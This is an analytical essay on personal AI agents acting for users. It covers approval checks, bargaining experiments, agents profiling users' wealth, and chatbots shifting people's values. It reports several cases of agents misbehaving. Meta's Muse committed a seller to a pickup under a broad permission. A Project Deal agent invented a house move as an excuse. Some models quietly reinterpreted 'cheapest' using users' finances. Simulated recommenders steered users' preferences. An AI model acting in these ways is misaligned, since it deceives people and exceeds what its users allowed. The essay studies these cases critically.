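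The large advantage of fixed rules over a calculation is that they can hold even when the agent has misread its user. An agent that is wrongly certain Nora wants a $400 flight still has to stop at the checkout. Meta and OpenAI have each added a check outside the main agent. Meta's Muse runs beside a second program, Sentinel, and Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's promise that nothing Muse does reaches the internet "unless the Sentinel approves it". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists safeguards that include a separate check before a dot acts and Custom Rules in which users set their preferences. These checks broadly resemble Carey's proposal, though neither company has shown that its checker is small or simple enough for people to verify. A checker that looks for leaked data also cannot detect that Nora would rather have gone to dinner.

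#### Approvals that last

Approving every step is tiring, so most products let one approval cover later actions. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Mistral's agent, Work, has an "always allow" button that approves one function for the rest of a session, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, but the person who builds the agent can alter this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. The builder may not be the person in whose name the agent sends email.

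A standing permission can cover decisions that the user never had in mind. Muse had permission to answer a seller's Facebook Marketplace messages, and it used that permission to arrange a pickup that the seller had expected to approve first, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The permission covered replies in general, and a reply can contain anything from a price to a promise to be at home. It would have been safer to let Muse answer questions but not make commitments.

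Products also differ in what happens when the user doesn't answer. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, needed the user's input for steps such as checking out a shopping cart, and required the user to watch sensitive tasks. But in some cases it could carry on if the user didn't respond to a request for feedback, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI also trained it to refuse bank transfers, as AARP reports. Refusal makes sense where a mistake could be ruinous and the user might approve without looking, but it means that users with a good reason for a transfer have to make it themselves.

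Stop buttons are less dependable than the switch in the off-switch game, where the robot waits for the human to decide. Mistral warns that stopping a running action is not guaranteed, and that if the action has already reached the outside system, the user should "consider it as done". A button that can stop an email only before it is sent is nearly useless to someone who delegated the task in order to do something else, though it helps someone who is watching the screen.

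Approval at the last step can also come too late to affect the decision that mattered. Suppose Nora's agent compares forty flights, drops the slow ones because it thinks an hour is worth $60 to her, and asks her to approve the best of the rest. She sees a reasonable flight at a reasonable price and says yes, without seeing the flights the agent ruled out based on its judgement of her values. An agent can also make a decision by doing nothing, which doesn't trigger a request for approval. If it files Zoe's invitation for Thursday under "low priority", it has made the decision about Thursday without sending a message or spending money.

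A better prompt would include the agent's judgement: "I left out a flight that was $100 cheaper because it takes three hours longer." This is barely longer than the usual request to confirm a purchase, and it lets Nora correct that judgement.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents often fail to notice when they need to ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents instructions with important details missing. The models had trouble telling these instructions from complete ones. When they did question a simulated user, they got useful information and their results improved significantly. In Ning and colleagues' phone test, models also often guessed when they should have asked.

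Making agents ask more often can lower the share of requests that help, but it may still be worthwhile. In the phone test, adding a stage for questions cut the share of Claude Sonnet 5's requests that produced something useful from 60 to 43 per cent. If each request imposes a burden c on the user and only the useful ones help, a useful answer must be worth at least c/0.60 = 1.7c before the change and c/0.43 = 2.3c after it to justify asking. Most people would accept that to avoid a dinner booking on the wrong day or with the wrong number of seats.

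Neither test varies how serious a mistake would be, though, and an agent needs to consider that as well as gaps in its instructions when deciding whether to ask. A model that asked about every missing party size and never about a lease could score well on both. A more demanding test would give the agent the same uncertainty at different stakes, as with Nora's $40 and $400 flights, and check whether it asked more often when more money was at stake. It would also include requests where asking would waste the user's time.

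In real use, people tolerate only a limited number of requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Programmers can do that because they are at the screen and can usually undo a bad edit. Nora can't watch her agent answer her friends while she writes a grant application, and she can't undo what it tells them.

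How developers score agents will affect how often they ask. Wu and colleagues propose an Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

U is the net value the agent delivers, mapped to a scale from −1 to 1. P is the burden of overseeing the agent relative to doing the work oneself, and λ (lambda) sets how much that burden counts. The index rightly penalises an agent that needs so much supervision that it saves no time, but it can also reward an agent for dropping a useful question. With λ at 0.5, an agent with U at 0.60 and P at 0.40 scores 0.40. If it asks half as often and its results get slightly worse, U falls to 0.55 and P to 0.20, and its score rises to 0.45. Whether that is an improvement depends on which questions it dropped.

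The index also limits the penalty for harm, because U can never fall below −1, but not the penalty for creating work. Wu and colleagues deliberately set no lower limit on the score, so that an agent that creates enormous amounts of work for its user scores extremely badly. With λ at 1, an agent that ruins its user without asking anything scores about −1, while one that gets nearly everything right but takes two and a half times the effort of doing the work oneself scores about −1.5. Most users would rather have the second agent, but training agents to maximise this score would push them towards the first.

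## Buying and negotiating for the user

Suppose Nora asks her agent to buy a used folding bicycle for the ride to the station, and a good one would be worth $80 to her. The purchase could go wrong in several ways:

- **Misread values.** The agent decides from her browsing that she would enjoy a racing bicycle, and it buys one for $70, a fair price. She hardly rides it, so it is worth $20 to her and she loses $50.
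- **Weak bargaining.** The agent finds the right bicycle but pays $75 when the seller would have taken $50. She gains $5 when she could have gained $30.
- **Personal facts used against her stated wish.** She asked for the cheapest folding bicycle on sale, which costs $50. The agent has seen her salary in an email and buys one for $75.

Nora's bank statement would look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. More information about her would help an agent that misreads her, but would do little for one that can't haggle and might worsen one that spends according to her salary. If she had to approve the purchase, she would probably reject the racing bicycle, but she might well accept either $75 price.

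### A week of trading at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a marketplace in which software agents bought and sold its employees' belongings, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. It was about as close as anyone has come to Toffler's meetings of OLIVERs. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes the marketplace and its results.

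Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each interview took less than ten minutes. Anthropic used the answers to write standing instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a $100 budget, which it paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary English on Slack, the company's messaging system. Once trading began, they could not consult their users. Anthropic adds that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

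The company ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in their items and exchanged them.

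Running the market four times let Anthropic compare how different models bargained over the same object. In one market a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38. In another, an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. The average differences were smaller:

| Comparison | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
| Selling one of the 44 items that each model sold in a mixed market | $3.64 more |
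| Selling one of the 161 items that sold in at least two markets | $2.68 more |
| Buying one of those 161 items | $2.45 less |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |

All four differences are statistically significant. The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars is a large share of it. The average participant in the real market took part in about five deals, counting both purchases and sales, so over a week a weaker agent might have cost its user around $14. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to make, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities. Still, the general finding fits earlier work such as Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), which reports that different agents have "wildly different negotiation skills".

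People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out.

That may be right, but the ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. An average near the middle could also come from equal numbers of deals unfair to buyers and to sellers, and Haiku did worse both as a buyer and as a seller. In the same survey, people saw everything their agents had bought and sold in each of the four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third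 of the time, so the sample is too small to establish a preference or rule one out.

The 11 may not have been mistaken, either. The agents had bought different things in different markets, and someone whose Haiku agent found a book they wanted might not mind that it cost $3 more. When goods are this cheap, the choice of item could easily matter more than the price.

In the clearest case of an agent choosing the wrong thing, one participant turned up to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic thought it uncanny that Claude had modelled his preferences so accurately after a short interview, and as a prediction of his taste the choice was perfect. But suppose a first board is worth $150 to him and a spare is worth $20. An agent that knows only that he likes this board will pay $100 for either. It also needs to know whether he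 already owns one, which it could have learned from a single question if the rules had allowed questions.

Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from a company that builds AI agents, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were self-selected and that the market wasn't especially competitive. An agent buying from a business might face another agent built to get the highest price, or one that tries to trick it into revealing how much its user would pay.

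### How the user's instructions affect the bargain

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent and others for a ruthless one, but the choice made little difference. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining went for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic allowed for this, the $6 difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

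The agents could follow instructions about manner. One participant, Rowan, asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Rowan's agent haggled over the broken bicycle while wiping away tears. Toughness may just be a poor strategy for an agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed transcripts from a large competition between negotiating agents. Gratitude, positivity and asking questions were associated with reaching deals and getting more out of them. Long conversations, which the paper treats as a sign of dominance, tended to end without a deal.

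Other features of the instructions seem to matter a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal was therefore worth $4,000 in total: the seller gained the amount above $18,000 and the buyer gained the amount below $22,000. Without a deal, both got nothing. Each person wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how well both sets did.

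This design removes differences in taste, because everyone wanted as large a share of the $4,000 as possible and the agents had that information. Differences between the prompts still accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in results, and measured characteristics of the people who wrote them accounted for about 17 per cent. If the agents were neutral tools, the results should have varied only because of randomness in the model's output. When people bargained over the same car themselves, they mostly split the money evenly. The agents' results varied at least as much, with one cluster at an even split and another at zero, where the agents had failed to agree.

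In notes on a talk also called *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that the writer's gender affected an agent's earnings, even though agents were never told it, and that the effect was the reverse of the one found when people bargain with each other. Among the characteristics measured, the strongest predictors were demographics, negotiating experience and behavior in other economic games.

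Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal *machine fluency*. Someone who lacks it can lose money even if the agent knows exactly what they want. For example, a seller might tell an agent never to accept less than $20,500, while a buyer tells another never to pay more than $19,500. These limits make a deal impossible, so the two sides together lose $4,000 in potential gains, even though each limit sounds prudent on its own. The experimenters warned participants against relying on such strict limits and encouraged them to describe a strategy.

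Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with this one. One possible reason is that Project Deal's instructions drew on interviews Claude conducted, while Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own. The interviews may have reduced differences in how well people express themselves. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, whether people had asked for aggression, and an experiment with 69 people could have missed a modest effect.

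The two experiments also had different results on whether the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made "not much of a difference", while in the other experiment Opus clearly outdid Haiku. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests studying the person, the prompt and the company that supplies the model as separate sources of variation, which seems sensible. A detailed strategy from the user may make up for a weaker model, but an agent given a few lines about a snowboard has to rely on its own skill.

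AI models can now negotiate well. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on exercises from a negotiation course at an elite business school. GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of the course and been coached just before the task. But in these exercises negotiators are told what their side wants, so an agent that negotiates better than most business students could still buy a snowboard for a user who already owns one.

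### When the agent knows what the user can afford

An agent with access to someone's email should be better at choosing what to buy for them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that access could also work against the user.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five facts. Each Alex was rich or short of money, had a senior or a junior job, was healthy or chronically ill, had a settled or a disrupted life, and lived in an expensive or a cheap neighbourhood. The agents, which ran on 13 different models, chose from 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 PhD programmes in computer science, all with fixed prices. Each agent searched the options and returned five recommendations, with no instruction to consider wealth. In most conditions it could also look up the user's profile or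 read their email.

The researchers measured the average price of the recommendations to the 16 rich users minus the average for the 16 who were short of money. Both groups made identical requests. Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to the wealthier users in every domain where the researchers could score them reliably. This table gives the gaps for five of the 13 models when they could look up the whole profile, and when the researchers hid one part of it:

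| Model | Flights: full profile | Flights: finances hidden | Flights: job hidden | Insurance per month: full profile | Insurance: finances hidden | Insurance: job hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
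| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $56 | −$7 | $77 |

Most of the gap came from the agents recommending more expensive options to rich users. Flights recommended to rich users cost $85 more than those recommended when the agents had no information about the user, and flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less. Recommended insurance cost $172 more per month for rich users and $14 less per month for poorer users.

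Hiding the user's finances nearly eliminated the gap. Hiding their job widened it for all five of these models, by 40 per cent for GPT-5.5 on insurance. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents then relied more on the remaining financial information. A user who blocked access to their employment history to protect themselves could therefore end up less protected.

The agents could also work out wealth from email. Each inbox held ten messages, two for each of the five facts, and the rich and poor versions had the same subject lines. A message headed "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in one version and wages of $31,400 in the other. No model showed a significant gap when it saw only the subject lines. Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $59 with the full inbox and $248 when it could open only two messages, probably because an agent limited to two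 messages tends to pick the financial ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial messages first in 97 per cent of the two-message trials, and its gap was also wider with two messages than with the full inbox.

### Why "the cheapest" is the telling request

These figures combine requests for simply a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, and a flight under $200. Someone who asks only for a flight hasn't said how to trade money against comfort, and a richer person may well prefer to pay for a direct one, so the figures don't prove that agents overcharge the rich. Nora's agent faces the same problem when it has to guess what an hour is worth to her.

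An agent that guesses the value of someone's time from their income is using a stereotype, as Rich's book recommender did. The guess will be right for many people, but not for a frugal millionaire, for example. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results can't show whether users were worse off, because the users were invented and couldn't be asked which flight they preferred.

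Asking for the cheapest flight removes most of that ambiguity. The same flights are the right answer for a rich Alex and a poor one, so wealth shouldn't affect the recommendations. But Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the rich users and $128 to the poorer ones. That $208 gap is the evidence that wealth influenced its choices. An average above $91, the cheapest fare, doesn't by itself show that the agent disobeyed, because it had to list five flights.

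The gaps for the other two models that Priyanshu and colleagues discuss here were far smaller, at $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. So Opus, which had the widest gap overall, mostly adjusted for wealth when the request left room for judgement. Priyanshu and colleagues call the whole pattern "adversarial delegation", which fits Gemini's response to the request for the cheapest flight. The term seems too strong for an agent that was asked for "a flight" and guessed that a rich person would like a direct one. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and the experiment used a neutral prompt that didn't warn the agents against profiling.

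The insurance request is a less clear test because it asked for the cheapest plan "covering basics", and people can reasonably disagree about what is basic. Even with flights, people arguably seldom mean "cheapest" literally. Nora might ask for the cheapest flight and still not want to change planes twice in the night. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as cheap for someone with this user's means.

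If so, the agent could recommend the direct flight and mention that a cheaper one exists. The models rarely did this when a rich user asked for the cheapest option. Most presented only the expensive flight, so the user had no reason to suspect that the agent had reinterpreted the request.

When users gave a number instead of an adjective, asking for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advice to avoid strict limits still applies to bargaining, as with the Camry, because a limit in a negotiation can prevent a deal that both sides would have liked, whereas a limit on a fixed-price flight only removes expensive options from the list. Nora could safely give her agent a maximum fare, but for the bicycle she would do better to explain what it is worth to her and what she would do without it.

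### What people give up by keeping the final say

Users could also protect themselves by letting the agent make suggestions but keeping the final decision. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tried to measure what users give up by doing this. In their study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Every player had coloured chips, and the experimenters assigned each colour a different value for each player, so the software could not misread what the chips were worth to them. On their turn, a player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline.

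Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Gemini-based system:

- The *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change.
- The *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted.
- The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could ignore the help on any turn. When asked afterwards which kind of help they would use again, 44 per cent chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent none of them.

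The delegate, however, had the largest estimated effect on the groups' gains. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible total gain. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's effect is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). It also implies a score of about 62 per cent. Agents playing only against each other reached 59.5 per cent, so either mixing people and agents helped or the delegate groups were a little lucky.

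Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and the coach helped less because people filtered out the software's best ideas. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, and these changes made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30 per cent of those who heard from the coach changed their offers. Time pressure may have contributed, because players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the software used about ten of them, leaving less time to think about its advice, which the delegate didn't require them to do.

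The experiment doesn't show that keeping control hurt the people who did so. In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer earned slightly more on average than those who did (0.218 against 0.201 of the largest possible group gain). They chose not to use it, so they may have been better players to begin with. They may also have benefited from the offers that other people's delegates made.

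### Whether earning more means being well represented

In the chip game and the Camry sale, a higher score is better because the experimenters told people to earn as much as they could and paid them for it. A person who sends an agent to a real market may also want things besides money.

Mark, a participant in Project Deal, told Claude that he would be trading with colleagues and that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold a lamp for $12 when hard bargaining would have got $15, a table of prices would show a $3 loss. But the agent would have done what he asked, and would have represented him better than one that pestered a colleague for the extra $3.

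The players who changed the adviser's offers may have had a similar concern. People in the earlier human-only games favoured even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which limited what the group could gain. Zhu and colleagues point out that such offers can also show that someone is trustworthy. That matters little in a nine-turn game between pseudonymous strangers, but it could matter a lot to people who share an office. If the adviser's users did care about fairness, the delegate earned more partly because it didn't take fairness into account.

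Earnings can also mislead when what matters is how the user spends their time. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, show that once an agent helps decide how much someone works, their income no longer reveals how well off they are. They are concerned with what this means for taxes, but a simple example shows the difficulty for one person. Suppose Nora does some consulting at $100 an hour, and h hours a month cost her 5h² dollars' worth of tiredness and lost evenings. Her benefit is then:

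benefit = 100h − 5h²

| Hours a month | Earnings | Cost to Nora | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500 | $125 | $375 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 15 | $1,500 | $1,125 | $375 |

An agent that books the user 15 hours of work earns her three times as much as one that books five, but leaves her no better off. Both serve her worse than one that books ten. Nobody could tell this from her earnings without also knowing how much of a burden the hours are to her.

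Even an agent that has the right formula for scoring options may not apply it. Zhang and colleagues had five AI systems choose between work schedules that differed in hours, pay, unmet needs and fatigue. When the systems could see each schedule's score and had no conflicting goal, they picked the best one in essentially every run. When they had to work out the scores from the formula themselves, their rankings agreed with it much less often.

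Low earnings don't prove that an agent represented its user well either, as the spare snowboard shows. An agent can also make a deal that suits its user while misrepresenting them to the other side. One agent in Project Deal arranged a free day out with a colleague's dog, which both people enjoyed, but it excused a slow reply by inventing a move to a new home. The false excuse was harmless there, but the same habit would be serious in a lease application.

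Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make markets more efficient by making it easier to search and bargain, but they leave the net effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question. A future version of Project Deal could help answer it by asking participants, before trading starts, what each item on sale would be worth to them, given what they already own, and which tactics they would be embarrassed to see used in their name. The researchers could then subtract the price of each purchase from its value to the buyer, which would have caught the snowboard purchase. They could also have the participants read the transcripts, which would have revealed the invented move.

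## Keeping up with changing values without steering them

Toffler wanted OLIVER to update itself as its owner's values changed. Facts are easier to update than values. ChatGPT's memory can change a July trip from planned to past once the dates have passed, but there is no equally clear sign of when Nora stops caring about getting home early.

Suppose she booked five fast flights about a year ago and has booked two slow ones this month, all with her own money and at the same prices. At least four different things could have happened:

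| Explanation | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her situation changed | Her son is away at camp, so she has no bedtime to get back for | Keep the old estimate and note when it applies |
| She is in a passing mood | A large bill has frightened her into saving money for a few weeks | Wait |
| Her values changed for good | She has come to love long journeys, because she reads on them | Revise the estimate |
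| The agent changed her | For months it has ended every trip with a note on what she could have saved | Tell her, and ask what she wants |

The bookings are identical in all four cases, so the agent needs other evidence to tell the cases apart. Some tests of agent memory now include such causes. *EvoArena* (2026) generates users whose preferences change because of new experiences, constraints or routines, or because the preference was only temporary. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can infer a changed preference from an event in the user's life before the user mentions the change.

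Records of people's real online activity show how often their interests fade, but not why. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) used such records to follow 1,554 sustained interests. In 77 per cent of cases the person kept coming back to the subject, and in 13 per cent the interest faded. The paper recommends giving faded interests less weight. That seems right for choosing what to show someone next, but a faded interest doesn't necessarily mean that the person's values have changed, since someone who stops reading about mortgages may have bought a house.

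### How fast to forget

*Time-Aware Music Recommender Systems* (2020) describes two common ways to give old evidence less weight. A time window ignores everything before a cut-off date. Exponential decay shrinks the weight of each piece of evidence steadily, usually by a formula such as:

weight = exp(−λt)

Here t is the age of the evidence and λ is the rate of forgetting. If the weight halves every six months, Nora's five fast bookings from a year ago each count for a quarter of a booking, while this month's slow ones count in full. The agent can apply the weights by raising the probability of each choice to the power of its weight before using Bayes' rule.

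The two candidate values are again $20 and $60 an hour. The probability of $60 is 0.89 if the agent weights all seven bookings equally, and 0.17 if it uses decay to give older bookings less weight. Decay helps if Nora's values have changed for good, because an agent with equal weights would need two more slow bookings before it favoured $20. But if a bill only frightened her for a while, an agent with decay will book slow flights next month when she wants fast ones again.

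If her son is at camp, neither number is right, because she wants slow flights while he is away and fast ones when he is home. No average of the two will show this. Decay, which gives older bookings less weight, does the most harm when the agent itself has changed what she wants, because the oldest bookings lose their weight first and are the only ones she made before the agent began to influence her.

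Forgetting also limits how much an agent can learn about anything that happens rarely. If Nora flies once every six months and always takes the fast flight, her bookings count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never adds up to more than two. Even after thirty years, the probability the agent assigns to $60 would not rise above 0.88. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) cautions that it may be too simple to assume recent ratings always matter more.

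An agent can note what each piece of evidence applies to, instead of fading everything at one rate. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write memory records with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted, meaning the user has asked the assistant to stop using the claim. An order for oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only", so it wouldn't affect next week's shopping. Nora's slow flights could have the scope "while her son is away".

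On multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences had changed, an agent with these records got 53.7 per cent right. The best of five other compact memory systems scored 48.9 per cent, and the agent scored 56.9 per cent when it could read the whole history. The labels for evidence, scope and status contributed little. When Lu and colleagues retrained the system to write plain notes without them, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points with one agent and 1.9 with another. On a test of carrying out tasks, one of the agents succeeded in all four attempts on 17 per cent of tasks with the plain notes and 13 per cent with the labelled records. Most of the gain in answering questions came from training the system to select what mattered for the request. The labelled records are still easier for a person to check, though the system made mistakes, especially with retracted preferences.

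### An agent that learns from itself

After Nora booked one fast flight, the agent put the probability of $60 at 0.73. Suppose it then books two fast flights for her without asking and counts them as her choices. The probability rises to 0.95, as if she had made all three bookings, although the agent has learned nothing about her since her own booking.

This can easily happen by accident. An airline sends the same confirmation email whoever made the booking, so an agent that learns from Nora's inbox will find its own bookings there under her name. Even if Nora values an hour at only $20, the choice model gives a 31 per cent chance that she would have booked that first fast flight herself, so nearly a third of users who value their time as she does could start the same spiral.

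Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this error, which they call self-delusion, in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program that watches the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. But if the program picks a box itself, without knowing where the prize is, and treats its pick as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the box contains the prize, though it is right only half the time.

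The remedy is to treat the program's own actions as *interventions*, meaning events that it brought about from outside the process it is trying to learn about. Nora's own bookings still go through Bayes' rule, but a booking by the agent leaves its estimate of v, the value of her time, where it was:

P(v | do(fast)) = P(v)

The "do" marks an intervention. After two bookings of its own, the agent should still be at 0.73.

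But the agent can learn from how Nora reacts. Suppose she reads one booking notice in five and, when she does, cancels the booking if she would have chosen the slow flight herself. If she cancels neither of two bookings, the probability should rise from 0.73 to 0.77. An agent that assumed she read every notice would raise it to 0.95, so an agent needs a rough estimate of how often she reads them.

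To make these distinctions later, the agent has to record who made each choice and what Nora saw at the time:

| Who chose | What Nora saw | How the agent should count it |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | The full list | As her choice, in full |
| The agent, without asking | Nothing until afterwards | Not as her choice |
| The agent, with her approval | One flight | As a sign that she found it acceptable |
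| Nora, after cancelling the agent's booking | The full list | As her choice, and as an error by the agent |

Lu and colleagues' records cite the evidence behind each claim but have no separate field for who made the choice. Memory tests tend to leave this out too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that one benchmark of changing user attributes doesn't record which fact changed, when it changed, or which user action caused the change.

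A good log doesn't create new evidence, so an agent that books every flight also has to let Nora choose some flights herself, from the full list and without a recommendation. The correction also assumes that the agent's bookings had no effect on her values. A year of fast flights might make her unwilling to sit through a slow one. The agent would then be right that she wants fast flights, but she would want them only because of its earlier bookings.

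### How much a chatbot can change someone

A short conversation with a chatbot can shift what people say matters to them, even if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Each person considered three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each. Three-quarters discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text that AI models had written about the dilemma.

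Participants who talked with an AI moved towards personal goals, mainly achievement and power, and away from social ones. Their shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger, on a scale from 1 to 6, than that of the group that only read. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking may explain part of the effect.

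If an agent updated its model of Nora right after a chat like this, it would record a change in her values that had faded by her next task. But if she answered a job offer right after the chat, her answer would stand even after the change had faded.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. The chatbot made people stricter or more lenient as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot didn't change their judgements. People found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing and didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The study was small and measured opinions about particular scenarios, which may change more easily than general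 values.

Knowing someone's values seems to make it easier to persuade them, and a personal delegate would know how to frame facts for its user. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had chatbots present the same facts about American defence spending to 336 people, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People's views moved in the intended direction when the framing matched their values, and may have moved the other way when it clashed.

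A growing preference for the software itself is the change in a user's values closest to a delegate's own interests. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

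They also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). The AI figure rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and hardly changed among those assigned impersonal ones. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the conversations probably caused the difference.

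That doesn't mean anybody's values changed. In the shorter experiments, people rated the AI as more supportive after trying it than they had expected, so many may have wanted the same support as before and found a new source of it. The studies also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to. If Nora starts confiding in her delegate instead of Zoe, the delegate shouldn't conclude that she cares less about Zoe.

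### When changing the person pays

An agent can influence people without a motive to do so if its designers score it on how satisfied people are and some people are easier to satisfy than others.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues showed this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to what a recommender offered them. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period pulled nearly everyone's preferences towards the same point, where their choices were more predictable. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers scored the same content by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the next-choice one got 1.99.

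They then trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting users' preferences away from where they started, or from where they would have drifted with random recommendations. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by users' starting preferences rose to 6.21. The researchers built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so the results show that recommenders can manipulate users, but not how often real ones do.

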